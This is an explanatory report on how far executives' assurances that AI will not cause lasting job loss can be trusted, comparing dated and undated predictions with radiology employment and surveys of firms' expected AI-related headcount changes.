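# Can executives' assurances that AI will not cause long-term job loss be trusted? The record of their predictions and of past technologies

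## What exactly do executives promise about AI and jobs?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which until recently needed a human mind, such as writing text and program code, answering customers or reading medical scans. Its rapid spread since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 has revived the old question of whether machines will leave fewer people with paid work. In a Quinnipiac poll of March 2026, which Lichtenberg cites in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* (2026), 70 per cent of Americans thought AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56 per cent a year before.

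Many company leaders accept that AI will change most jobs and end some, but say that employment as a whole will not suffer in the long run. This report calls a public statement of that view by a company leader an assurance, and one predicting that AI will cause large job losses a warning. Opinion among chief executives has moved towards the assurances. The consultancy EY-Parthenon found that the share who expected major job losses from AI fell from 46 per cent in January 2025 to 20 per cent in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech CEOs Walk Back Dire AI Job Loss Predictions*.

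Some leaders of AI companies have warned of job losses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in May 2025 that half of all junior office jobs might disappear within one to five years, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI also predicted deep cuts to office work. Amodei and Altman have since softened their predictions, according to *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026).

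### The assurances of 2025 and 2026

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has spoken about AI and jobs often, and more firmly over time. In May 2025, he told an audience at the Milken Institute, a think tank, that "some jobs will be lost, some jobs will be created", and that they would lose their jobs to "somebody who uses AI" rather than to an AI (Milken Institute, *A New Innovation Economy*, 2025). In an interview with CNN (2025) on 13 July, he said that productivity gains would lead to job losses "if the world runs out of ideas", but that productivity and employment had risen together over the past 300 years.

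A year later, Huang had dropped the condition. At Nvidia's conference in Taipei in June 2026, he called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense" and pointed out that companies were hiring more software engineers, as IBTimes UK's *Jensen Huang Calls AI Job-Loss Fears 'Complete Nonsense'* (2026) reports. Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) reports that he used the same phrase about the idea that AI will "destroy half of the American jobs" in a July interview at the opening of a factory extension in Fort Worth, Texas. Axios' *Nvidia CEO* (2026) quotes his claim in the same interview that automation is "increasing the amount of jobs that the world needs". Days later, he told young founders in San Francisco that the story of AI destroying jobs was "exactly backwards".

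Huang's statements commit him to quite different things. A rise in the number of software engineers doesn't show what will happen to clerks or translators. If AI destroyed a fifth of American jobs, Huang would still be right that it had not destroyed half. Only his remark about the jobs the world needs concerns the total number of jobs, and those jobs may not go to people. On CNN, Huang spoke of a worldwide shortage of 30 to 40 million skilled workers and proposed filling those jobs with robots.

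David Solomon, chief executive of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, bases his assurance on history. "There will be disruption", he said on CNN in autumn 2025, but "we find new jobs" (Fortune, 2025). In a *New York Times* op-ed in May 2026, he wrote that the American economy has "a long track record of creating new jobs" when disruption comes, and he saw no reason for this to stop. The op-ed cites growth of 145 per cent in US civilian employment since 1962, but that figure describes the past. He gave a timeframe for a prediction only when he spoke about his own bank. Its hiring will "contract a little" over the next three years, he said on a Bloomberg podcast, according to The News International's *Goldman Sachs CEO says AI is changing work, not eliminating jobs* (2026). The two statements do not conflict, since his assurance is about the economy as a whole and does not cover any one employer.

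Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and co-head of the AI start-up Prometheus, has used the boldest wording. "AI is going to create a labor shortage", he said on 17 June 2026 at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris. He argued that people have "endless" things they want to do and that AI will lower the barriers that hold them back, so demand for human effort will grow. Gioino (2026), in *‘AI is going to create a labor shortage’*, notes that he did not address the current layoff figures. He had explained the shortage differently to CNBC (2026) on 20 May, saying that AI would make goods so cheap that many couples could live on one income, and so "one of the people is going to drop out of the workforce". Either change could leave employers short of staff, but the one he described in May involves fewer people working, so a "labour shortage" does not necessarily mean more people in jobs.

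Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, makes his assurance depend on who gets the technology. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, his essay of 10 August 2026, predicts "more employment over time rather than less", because people with very capable AI assistants will start businesses that once needed capital and large teams. He writes that the outcome depends on whether people's abilities grow as fast as automation does, and he expects "a much harder transition" if the laboratories that concentrate on automating office work take the lead. In the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg predicts more jobs and entrepreneurship if superintelligence is widely distributed*, he said there will be more jobs, "not fewer", provided that superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity, reaches people widely. He does not say how widely, so if jobs disappeared, he could answer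 that the condition had not been met.

Zuckerberg also said in summer 2026 that the work around AI "has net created a lot of jobs" because somebody has to build the infrastructure, Outlook Business reports. This claim about the present is easier to check than a prediction, but he gave no count. Axios points out that many of the construction jobs are temporary and that finished data centres employ few people.

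### Jobs, tasks and exposure

Huang bases his argument on a distinction between tasks and jobs that economists also use. A task is one unit of work, such as reading a scan, and a job is a bundle of tasks. In San Francisco he said that a job has a purpose involving many tasks, and that the purpose remains when a machine takes over some of them. His usual example is radiology. Radiologists read images, but they also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs*.

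The distinction is sound, but it does not by itself protect anyone's job. Suppose an office employs ten clerks, each of whom spends half the week on a task that AI can now do. The employer can keep all ten and have them do twice as much of the remaining work. If the office doesn't need twice as much, the employer can keep five clerks and cut the other five jobs, even though AI can do only half of each clerk's work. Huang said in San Francisco that AI "doesn't necessarily eliminate jobs", which is true in both cases. To conclude that employment will rise, he must also assume that plenty of extra work is waiting. He says it is, because hospitals have a backlog of patients and software companies have a backlog of ideas.

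Economists use "exposure" to mean the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do, or that people already use it for. In the office, the clerks' exposure is 50 per cent, but anywhere from none to five in ten could lose their jobs. News reports often treat the two as the same. Goldman's economists estimate that AI could automate tasks that fill about a quarter of US working hours, according to AEI's *Don’t Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026). That is an estimate of exposure, and it does not mean that a quarter of workers will lose their jobs.

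### An economy of 100 jobs

The meaning of "no job loss" also depends on two distinctions. The first is between gross job loss, which counts every job eliminated, and net job loss, which is the number eliminated minus the number created over a stated period and area. The second is between the unemployment rate and the employment rate. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job. The labour force includes only people who are working or looking for work, so the rate leaves out jobless people who have stopped looking. The employment rate is the share of a whole population, usually of working age, that has a job, so it still includes those people in the population.

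A hypothetical town has 125 adults of working age and 100 jobs. Five adults are looking for work, and twenty are studying, caring for relatives or otherwise not looking. AI then eliminates twenty jobs. The right-hand columns show two possible outcomes some years later.

| | Before | 20 jobs lost, 20 created | 20 jobs lost, 10 created |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a job | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| People looking for work | 5 | 5 | 5 |
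| People neither working nor looking | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Gross job loss | – | 20 | 20 |
| Net job loss | – | 0 | 10 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.8% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| Employment rate | 80% | 80% | 72% |

If twenty new jobs replace the twenty old ones, a mayor can truthfully announce that AI has caused no net job loss in the town. But employers might give the new jobs to the five people who were already looking and to fifteen students who have just graduated. Of the twenty people who lost their jobs, five might now be looking for work, while fifteen have given up and live on savings or a partner's wage. The town would then have the same number of people employed, unemployed and outside the labor force as before, even though all twenty had lost their livelihood.

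If only ten new jobs appear, the town has a net loss of jobs, yet the unemployment rate rises by just half a percentage point because most of those left without work have stopped looking. The employment rate falls by eight points. Bezos's May forecast would look the same in these statistics, although his second earners would leave work by choice. To distinguish people who chose to leave from those who gave up looking, statisticians have to ask people outside the labour force whether they want a job.

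David George of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who called the AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy" in May 2026, gave a real example of the same arithmetic. He wrote that after the spreadsheet arrived, the United States lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Those figures give a net gain of about half a million jobs, but they don't show how many of the bookkeepers became analysts.

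Goldman's own figures differ widely depending on what it measures. Besides the bank's estimate of exposure, there is a forecast of gross job losses by its economist Joseph Briggs, who expects AI to displace about 9 per cent of the US workforce, some 15 million people, over a decade. Earlier in 2026 the bank also put the net loss in the most affected industries at 11,000 jobs a month. All these figures are consistent with Solomon's assurance if new jobs elsewhere make up the difference.

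### Four meanings of "no long-term job loss"

One meaning of the phrase is that total employment will not fall. A lasting drop in the number of people at work would count against that, but this test is lenient when the population is growing. If the town grew to 150 adults and 110 jobs, it would have ten more jobs than before, but its employment rate would have fallen from 80 per cent to 73. Solomon's 145 per cent is also based on a count, with no adjustment for population growth. A stricter test is to compare the employment rate of people aged about 25 to 54, whom longer schooling and retirement affect less, across years when the economy is in similar health. A fall would count against the assurance only if it left employment lower than it would have been without AI.

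A more modest promise is that unemployment will return to normal after a period of disruption. An unemployment rate that stayed above its earlier range for years after a recession would contradict this. A normal rate would support it only weakly, because the rate also falls when people stop looking for work.

The promise that matters to someone who has just lost their job is that displaced workers will find comparable work. To test it, researchers have to follow the same people for years and compare their pay with that of similar workers who kept their jobs. If most displaced workers still earned much less after five or ten years, the promise would have failed, even if total employment were at a record high.

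The phrase may also imply that wages will not fall. Everyone in the town could have a job again but earn two-thirds of their old pay. Years of falling real (inflation-adjusted) wages would be evidence against this promise, particularly if wages fell most in occupations highly exposed to AI.

Sorted by these meanings, the four executives have committed themselves as follows.

| | Total employment will not fall | Unemployment will return to normal | Displaced workers will find comparable work | Wages will hold up |
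|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Yes; in 2025 only if ideas do not run out | Implied | No; some will lose out to people who use AI | No; he hopes the gains will "lift society" |
| Solomon | Yes, for the United States | Implied | Unclear | No |
| Bezos | Implied in June; in May he expected many to stop working | Yes, a shortage of workers | Only for some, such as software engineers | Indirectly; he expects prices to fall |
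| Zuckerberg | Yes, if AI spreads widely | Implied, on the same condition | No; he expects AI tutors to ease the change | No; he speaks of shared prosperity |

The assurances are thus much firmer about the total number of jobs than about what happens to the people who lose theirs. Solomon's "we find new jobs" obscures this difference because "we" can mean a nation, in which one person's new job makes up for another's lost one, or the people who were laid off. A worried employee will tend to hear the second meaning, but the historical record Solomon appeals to, as he states it, concerns the nation.

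The predictions also lack the details needed to score them. None of the four gives a number of jobs or a date by which employment should have recovered, and the place is often vague. Solomon writes about the United States, but Huang moves between American jobs and the world's, and Zuckerberg writes of humanity. Amodei's warning, whatever its merits, and Briggs's forecast both include a share of jobs and a deadline. The missing date matters most, because no number of bad years can disprove a prediction about an unspecified long run. A few good years would not confirm it either. Briggs finds that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, so a fair test of any of the four promises must cover at least one recession and the recovery after it.

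## How have leaders' predictions about AI and total employment turned out?

Only one of the best-known predictions about AI and jobs from the past ten years has passed its final deadline. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and he was wrong about their jobs. The other warnings with dates have not yet reached their final deadlines, and Huang, Solomon, Bezos and Zuckerberg gave no dates by which to judge their assurances.

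The table applies the same rule to warnings and assurances. A prediction counts as not yet due until the last date the speaker allowed, and as right or wrong after that. It counts as untestable if it has no date or if nobody could measure the outcome. Three of the people in the table do not lead companies: Hinton was a scientist who worked part-time at Google, Peter McCrory is Anthropic's head of economics, and Robert Atkinson works at a think tank.

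| Speaker and date | Prediction | Last deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | AI will do better than radiologists; "stop training radiologists now" | 2026 | AI does well on many narrow tests; the US has more radiologists | Wrong about jobs, partly right about AI |
| Kai-Fu Lee, January 2019 | AI will displace about 40% of the world's jobs | 2034, or 2044 in his looser wording | Far below 40% | Not yet due |
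| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could end half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | May 2030 | US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 | Not yet due |
| Altman, June 2025 | "A lot of jobs will go away", but people will find new things to do | None | He says AI has cost fewer jobs than he expected | Untestable |
| Vinod Khosla, July 2025 | AI will be able to do 80% of any job | July 2030 | Open | Not yet due |
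| Atkinson, September 2025 | The US will have more white-collar jobs than now | September 2027 | Open | Not yet due |
| Suleyman, early 2026 | AI will be able to automate most white-collar work | Summer 2027 | He has since said that AI will not take over the jobs by then | Not yet due |
| Solomon, May 2026 | The US will go on creating new jobs | None | – | Untestable |
| Altman, May 2026 | There will be no "jobs apocalypse" | None | – | Untestable |
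| Huang, June 2026 | Talk of AI reducing jobs is "complete nonsense" | None | – | Untestable |
| Bezos, June 2026 | AI will create a labour shortage | None | – | Untestable |
| McCrory, July 2026 | AI will not noticeably raise US unemployment within a year | July 2027 | Open | Not yet due |
| Zuckerberg, August 2026 | Employment will grow if AI spreads widely | None | – | Untestable |

### Radiologists since 2016

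Hinton made his prediction at a machine-learning conference in Toronto. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern AI in which software learns from many examples, would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that "it might be 10", according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on the stage objected and that he found the argument compelling himself. Gans now separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. In his view, Hinton was an expert on whether AI could read images but had no special knowledge of the law, insurance or the rest of a radiologist's work, which also affected whether hospitals would need fewer doctors.

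AI did learn to read images. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, CheXNet, a 2017 model, detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most of them look for one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them in a day. About 60 per cent of the models cover stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans in American hospitals.

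The models also do worse in hospitals than in tests. Their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply the training data. Developers tend to train them on clear pictures with an undisputed diagnosis, which are also the easiest cases for doctors. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

Doctors had seen the same gap twenty years earlier. The FDA approved software for reading mammograms in 1998, after doctors did better with it in trials, and by 2010 American clinics were using it on about three-quarters of mammograms. But researchers who analysed 430,000 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 found that clinics with the software did 20 per cent more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, stopped paying extra for it in 2018.

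Law and insurance also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the scheme for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses made by software alone, because one fault could harm thousands of patients.

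Even software that read every scan perfectly would leave radiologists with other work. Researchers who followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that the radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. That figure may be too low today. A reader commenting on Mousa's article said that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans.

The number of practising radiologists in the United States rose by about 12 per cent between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. Much of the increase only matched population growth, since the number per 100,000 Americans rose from 11.1 to 11.5. The boom is in pay and vacancies. Radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and 1,470 of the 7,469 posts on offer in May 2026 had been open for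 more than 60 days.

Researchers disagree about how much demand for scans has helped radiologists' employment. By one count, caseloads rose by a quarter between 2018 and early 2025. But a 2026 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, whose first author was the Harvard economist David Cutler, argued that imaging use had declined and so the country had not needed more radiologists. The Neiman Institute, which studies radiology policy, replied that the article relied on data ending in 2016 and that CT and MRI use has grown substantially since (Gonzalez 2026, *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce*). If the institute is right, radiology illustrates Huang's claim that there is extra work to be done. But if the jobs depend mainly on rules about who may read a scan, changing those rules could end many of them.

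Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that he was prepared to start replacing radiologists with AI in some circumstances once regulation allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*.

In May 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects AI and radiologists to read most images together, which will make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". He has given no date for this, and greater efficiency could lead to more scans or fewer radiologists.

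His original warning may have done some harm. A trainee radiologist wrote in The New Republic that at least a few people they knew had chosen other careers because of such predictions. But few people seem to have done so, since the number of radiologists in training rose by about 23 per cent between 2010 and 2024.

Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. Their job was clearly at risk from AI, so he argues that its survival should make people more confident that AI will not displace humans. But radiologists have protection that most workers lack. No law requires a licensed professional to check each decision to remove content from Facebook or Instagram, for example, and Mousa notes that machines now make 94 and 98 per cent of those decisions respectively. Radiology is better evidence about jobs with varied tasks, strict rules and serious consequences for mistakes than about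 work in general. The evidence also comes mostly from narrow models, whereas newer ones can handle many kinds of image.

### Kai-Fu Lee's 40 per cent

Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor who once ran Google's business in China, said on the American television programme *60 Minutes* in January 2019 that AI would "displace about 40 percent of the jobs in the world" within 15 years, according to WDEF's *Expert says AI will displace 40% of world's jobs*. When the interviewer, Scott Pelley, pressed him on the figure, Lee said the jobs would be "displaceable".

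The change of word turns a forecast of gross job loss into an estimate of exposure. Fox News' *Will robots take over doctors' jobs?* also quotes Lee, in the same interview, speaking of the 40 per cent arriving "whether it is 15 or 25 years", which moves the last deadline from 2034 to 2044.

If Lee's original forecast had played out at an even pace, about a fifth of the world's jobs would be gone by now. Nothing like that has happened, but he never said the pace would be even. On 2 December 2026 he told a *Fortune* conference in Macau that 40 per cent now looked "very conservative", because language models and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had advanced faster than he expected (Ganglani, 2026, *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*). This is evidence about what AI can do, so it supports the claim that jobs are "displaceable" much better than the claim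 that they will be "displaced". He gave no new percentage or date.

### Dario Amodei's warnings, 2025–2026

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that within one to five years AI could halve the number of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. US unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*). The fastest version of his forecast was therefore wrong, but the five-year period does not end until May 2030.

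The unemployment part of Amodei's prediction will be easy to check, because the government publishes the rate every month. No official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs, so people could reasonably disagree in 2030 about whether half of them had disappeared. Amodei also said "could", so strictly speaking his claim would not be disproved even if the losses never happened. The table still lists it as a prediction that can turn out wrong, because he was urging governments and companies to prepare.

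Others have exaggerated Amodei's claim when repeating it. Rogelberg says Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs, but Amodei was referring only to entry-level ones. Most office workers are not in entry-level jobs, so this would be a much larger loss than Amodei predicted.

In January 2026, Amodei went further. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned that it could create a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay. *CEOs at Davos were split on how bad the AI job wipeout* (Shontell, 2026) paraphrases him as saying at the World Economic Forum that month that software engineers were six to twelve months from being obsolete. The twelve months end in January 2027. The paraphrase doesn't make clear whether "obsolete" meant that AI could write the code or that companies would no longer need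 engineers.

In May 2026 he sounded milder, saying that when AI automates 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent expands to fill people's time. News reports said he was backing away from his warnings, but in June, according to Lichtenberg, he argued that large and enduring job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He also called for wage insurance and a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. None of these later statements gave a new figure or deadline, so the May 2025 forecast is still the one to check against the results.

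McCrory, his own head of economics, sounds much calmer. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", he wrote in July 2026, "at least not because of AI". Both men could be right, since unemployment could stay low until July 2027 and still reach 10 per cent by 2030. McCrory's forecast is better than most because it has a date. But he did not define "noticeably", and testing "because of AI" would require an estimate of what unemployment would have been without the technology.

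### Altman and Suleyman change their minds

Altman's admission that he was "pretty wrong" is probably the most quoted revision of 2026, but it is hard to say what he was wrong about. In June 2025, he said on his brother Jack's podcast that "a lot of jobs will go away", but also that people had always been good at finding new things to do and that he did not believe this would ever run out. Solomon could have made the same forecast, which combines gross job losses with an assurance about new work and includes no number or date.

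On 26 May 2026, Altman told the head of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" about the technology when they launched ChatGPT in 2022, but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026), so his admission concerns the speed of the losses. He cited no employment figures. As an example, he said he had let AI answer his messages, found that people care about dealing with a person, and gone back to answering some of them himself. He no longer expects a "jobs apocalypse", but said "it still may" come.

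Early in 2026, Suleyman said that AI would be able to automate most white-collar work within 18 months, or by the summer of 2027. *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that in June he said AI would automate mundane tasks in that time but would not take over white-collar jobs. On 6 October he cited a forecast by the Nobel prize-winning economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would affect only about 5 per cent of human work in ten years, according to Sina's *10年内仅5%* (2026). That forecast is far below Suleyman's original prediction, although AI had not become less capable in the meantime.

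Hinton, Lee and Suleyman each made a statement that the public took to be about jobs, and each later retreated, saying or implying that he had meant tasks. All three know a great deal about what AI can do, but how employers will respond is a separate question, and Hinton got that one wrong.

### What a failed warning proves

Rogelberg's article calls Altman's and Amodei's changes of mind "two reversals" and Solomon's unchanged position "a vindication". But Solomon claims that the economy will keep replacing the jobs it loses, with no end date. We would expect low unemployment a year after Amodei's forecast if Solomon is right, but also if large losses begin in 2029. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to conclude that the optimists must be right because the pessimists were wrong.

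Seeing no lasting job losses in the first months is only weak evidence that none will come, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that in May 2025 someone thought it equally likely that AI would or would not cause lasting job losses, and that any losses were equally likely to first become visible at any time in the following 15 years. By December 2026 about a tenth of that period had passed, so the chance of having seen no losses was about 90 per cent if they were coming and 100 per cent if they were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then raises the chance of no lasting loss from 50 per cent to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.45), or about 53 per cent. For someone who expected any losses to show within five years, it rises to about 59 per cent.

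The calculation favors the assurances because it assumes that AI has done no visible damage yet. McCrory himself notes that employers have been hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. Predictions of mass unemployment by 2026 were wrong, but the calculation leaves predictions of it for the 2030s almost as credible as before.

Some assurances could still prove right even if a warning about job losses came true. The head of an Asian technology company, speaking to Shontell at Davos, predicted a V-shaped curve, with jobs falling steeply over the next few years and then rising steeply. If unemployment reached 15 per cent in 2029, Amodei would be right about the rate, but jobs could still recover later, as this executive predicted.

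Hinton and Amodei gave numbers or dates, so their predictions can be checked. Huang has given neither, so the fact that he hasn't been proved wrong doesn't show that his predictions are reliable. Some warnings of job loss are also too vague to check. Elon Musk, for example, has said that in a benign future with AI "probably none of us will have a job", but he gave no year.

### Which predictions people remember

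A list of famous predictions cannot show how often leaders are right, because failures become famous more easily than successes. Chicago Booth Review calls Hinton's remark "something of a byword" for AI job forecasts gone wrong. The same article cites the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who said in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Both men were eminent, and their mistaken predictions were bold and easy to summarize, which probably helped make them famous.

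Hinton's forecast about radiologists is remembered far more widely than a better one. *Prediction Machines*, by Gans and his co-authors, examined Hinton's claim and listed five roles that people would keep in medical imaging in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine. It added that radiologists might lose even these roles to other specialists. This forecast was careful and has held up so far, but it makes a poor headline. Gans went back to it only after reading Mousa's article, to check whether he had repeated Hinton's mistake, and he might have written about it less cheerfully if he had.

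To measure how reliable executives' predictions are, researchers would have to collect every dated prediction from a given year, such as 2016, before looking at what happened, and then score them all. The list would probably include many forecasts of small changes that have since been forgotten. It would also leave out most assurances, because they have no dates. An assurance without a date is hard to prove wrong, so the public record contains well-known warnings that failed but hardly any failed assurances.

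### A bet with a deadline

Robert Atkinson made a testable assurance in September 2025, when he offered in ITIF's *Hey, AI Job Doomers* to bet $100 that the United States would have more white-collar jobs in September 2027 than it had then. He was answering the investor Vinod Khosla, who had said in July that AI would be able to do 80 per cent of any job within five years and that by 2040 people would not need to work to survive. Atkinson invited other investors and chief executives to take the bet.

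He named a place, a starting point, an end point and a direction, and he would lose money if he were wrong. He did not define "white-collar". The two sides could settle that by choosing an official data series in advance, such as the government's count of people in management, professional, sales and office occupations. They would also need to agree whether to adjust for population growth.

The result would not settle whether AI will cause long-term job loss. Atkinson could lose because of an ordinary recession, or win because companies were slow to adopt AI. Khosla could accept the bet, lose it and still be right about 2030, because he forecast what AI will be able to do, not how many people will have jobs. To test the assurances themselves, Huang or Solomon would have to offer a longer bet, for example that the employment rate of Americans aged 25 to 54 will be no lower in 2035 than in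 2025.

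## How well do executives predict AI's effect on their own workforce?

So far, executives have expected AI to change their own workforces more than it has. They should predict this more accurately than AI's effect on the whole economy, because they know their companies' budgets and hiring plans and can influence the outcome. But most of the evidence covers only a year or so, and it nearly always relies on executives' judgement of which changes AI has caused.

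### Expected and reported cuts in McKinsey's surveys

The consultancy McKinsey has come closest to a direct test. In the summer of 2025 it asked people in organisations that use AI how the technology would change their total headcount over the next year, and about a year later it asked what had happened. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

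| Effect of AI on headcount | Expected in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Expected in 2026 for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 32% | 14% | 39% |
| Little or no change | 43% | 66% | 43% |
| Increase | 13% | 8% | 10% |
| Don't know | 12% | 13% | 8% |

More than twice as many respondents had expected a decline as reported one. Increases were also less common than expected, so respondents had overestimated change in both directions. Even so, more of them expected cuts in 2026 than in 2025.

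Most of the people who answered in 2026 had not answered in 2025. The headcount question received 1,753 answers in 2025 and 1,521 in 2026, and only 552 people completed both surveys. McKinsey says the pattern was the same among those 552, so a change in who answered probably doesn't explain the gap.

But McKinsey has not published how each of the 552 answered, so nobody outside the firm can tell whether the organisations that cut jobs were the ones that had expected to. If all of the 14 per cent that cut jobs had expected to, about 44 per cent of the predicted cuts took place, but if only half had, the figure falls to about 22 per cent.

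The timing also slightly favours the sceptics. The second survey closed on 8 June 2026, but the forecast year ended between 25 June and 29 July, depending on when each person answered the 2025 survey. Some cuts may have come in the remaining weeks, though probably not enough to double the total.

Respondents ranged from chief executives to junior staff, who may not know why a post was left empty. The survey also counted only changes of at least 3 per cent as a decline or an increase, so a company of 10,000 people that employed 200 fewer because of AI would fall under "little or no change".

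If the same proportion of expected cuts came true again, about 17 per cent of respondents would report a decline in 2027. One year of data is a weak basis for that estimate, particularly because companies are using AI more. The share of large organisations that had put AI agents into wide use rose from 27 to 40 per cent between the two surveys.

### What executives tell central banks

Researchers working with the central banks of the United States, Britain and Germany, and with Macquarie University in Australia, asked nearly 6,000 senior executives the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90 per cent said AI had not affected their firm's employment over the previous three years. The average reported effect was close to zero, with small falls in Britain and the United States and small rises in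 Germany and Australia.

The same executives expected AI to have a larger effect over the next three years. While 63 per cent still predicted no effect, 18 per cent expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by less than 5 per cent, and 8 per cent expected a bigger fall. The researchers estimated the average expected fall at 0.7 per cent, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries.

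That total probably understates what the executives expected. The researchers weighted each country by its number of responses, so the United States counted for less than Britain or Germany despite having far more workers. American executives expected a fall of 1.2 per cent, which would be 1.5 million jobs in the United States alone, out of about 125 million. British executives expected a fall of 1.4 per cent.

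British firms that expected to shrink said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. Such cuts are harder to see than layoffs, and they affect job seekers instead of current employees.

Employees were more hopeful: about 3,000 American workers answered the same questions, and on average they expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent over three years. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) rightly compares this with the forecast of American executives, who expected a fall of 1.2 per cent, rather than with the four-country average. However, the workers and executives did not come from the same companies, and nobody will know which group was right until about the end of 2028.

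The researchers trust the executives' forecasts because earlier ones were informative. They compared what firms in the American and British surveys had predicted about their total employment with what happened a year later. In one test, with about 40,700 observations, the slope was 0.47, meaning that a firm that expected to grow by 10 percentage points more than another grew by only 4.7 points more on average. The forecasts helped predict which firms would grow faster, but they overstated the differences between firms roughly twofold.

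The test also concerned total employment, which executives can read off the payroll. To forecast the effect of AI, they must estimate how many people they would have employed without it. They can't observe that number, so a wrong forecast about AI is harder to detect and learn from.

### The finance chiefs' half a million jobs

A survey of American finance chiefs gives a similarly modest figure for a single year. Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond run the survey, and 734 executives answered its questions on AI in late 2025 and early 2026. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) estimates from their answers that AI will reduce US employment by 501,836 jobs in 2026, or about 0.4 per cent. The estimate's range of about 262,000 to 741,000 jobs reflects only sampling error and does not account for the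 possibility that the executives are wrong.

News reports have made the survey sound more like a list of planned layoffs than it was. The researchers asked finance chiefs which roles and responsibilities AI would replace, and 44 per cent described at least one. Angelo (2026), in *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*, writes that these 44 per cent planned AI-related job cuts. But a finance chief whose software now enters the invoices could be among them without planning to cut the clerk's job. The "9x" in the headline compares the 502,000 jobs with some 55,000 layoffs that employers blamed on AI in 2025. The two figures measure different things, because the 502,000 is a net change in employment, which includes posts that firms never fill.

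The expected losses were at companies with at least 500 employees, which said that AI had made almost no difference to their headcount in 2025 but would lower it by 0.7 per cent in 2026. Smaller companies expected a tiny increase. Both groups expected routine clerical work's share of jobs to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028. Bookkeepers and office clerks could therefore see a large change even if total headcount changes little.

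Baslandze and colleagues also found that the finance chiefs' past forecasts of revenue, prices, wages and costs came close to the actual results. The researchers did not test forecasts of employment or of AI's effects, so the half-million figure may not be as accurate.

One early sign suggests that the executives are right at least about the direction of AI's effect. De Lima, Johnston and Malin (2026), of the data company S&P Global, report that AI's effect on employment in their business survey turned modestly negative in 2026, after being neutral to slightly positive in 2025. Only 24 per cent of enterprises named a lower headcount as an aim of their AI spending, while 64 per cent named more efficient processes.

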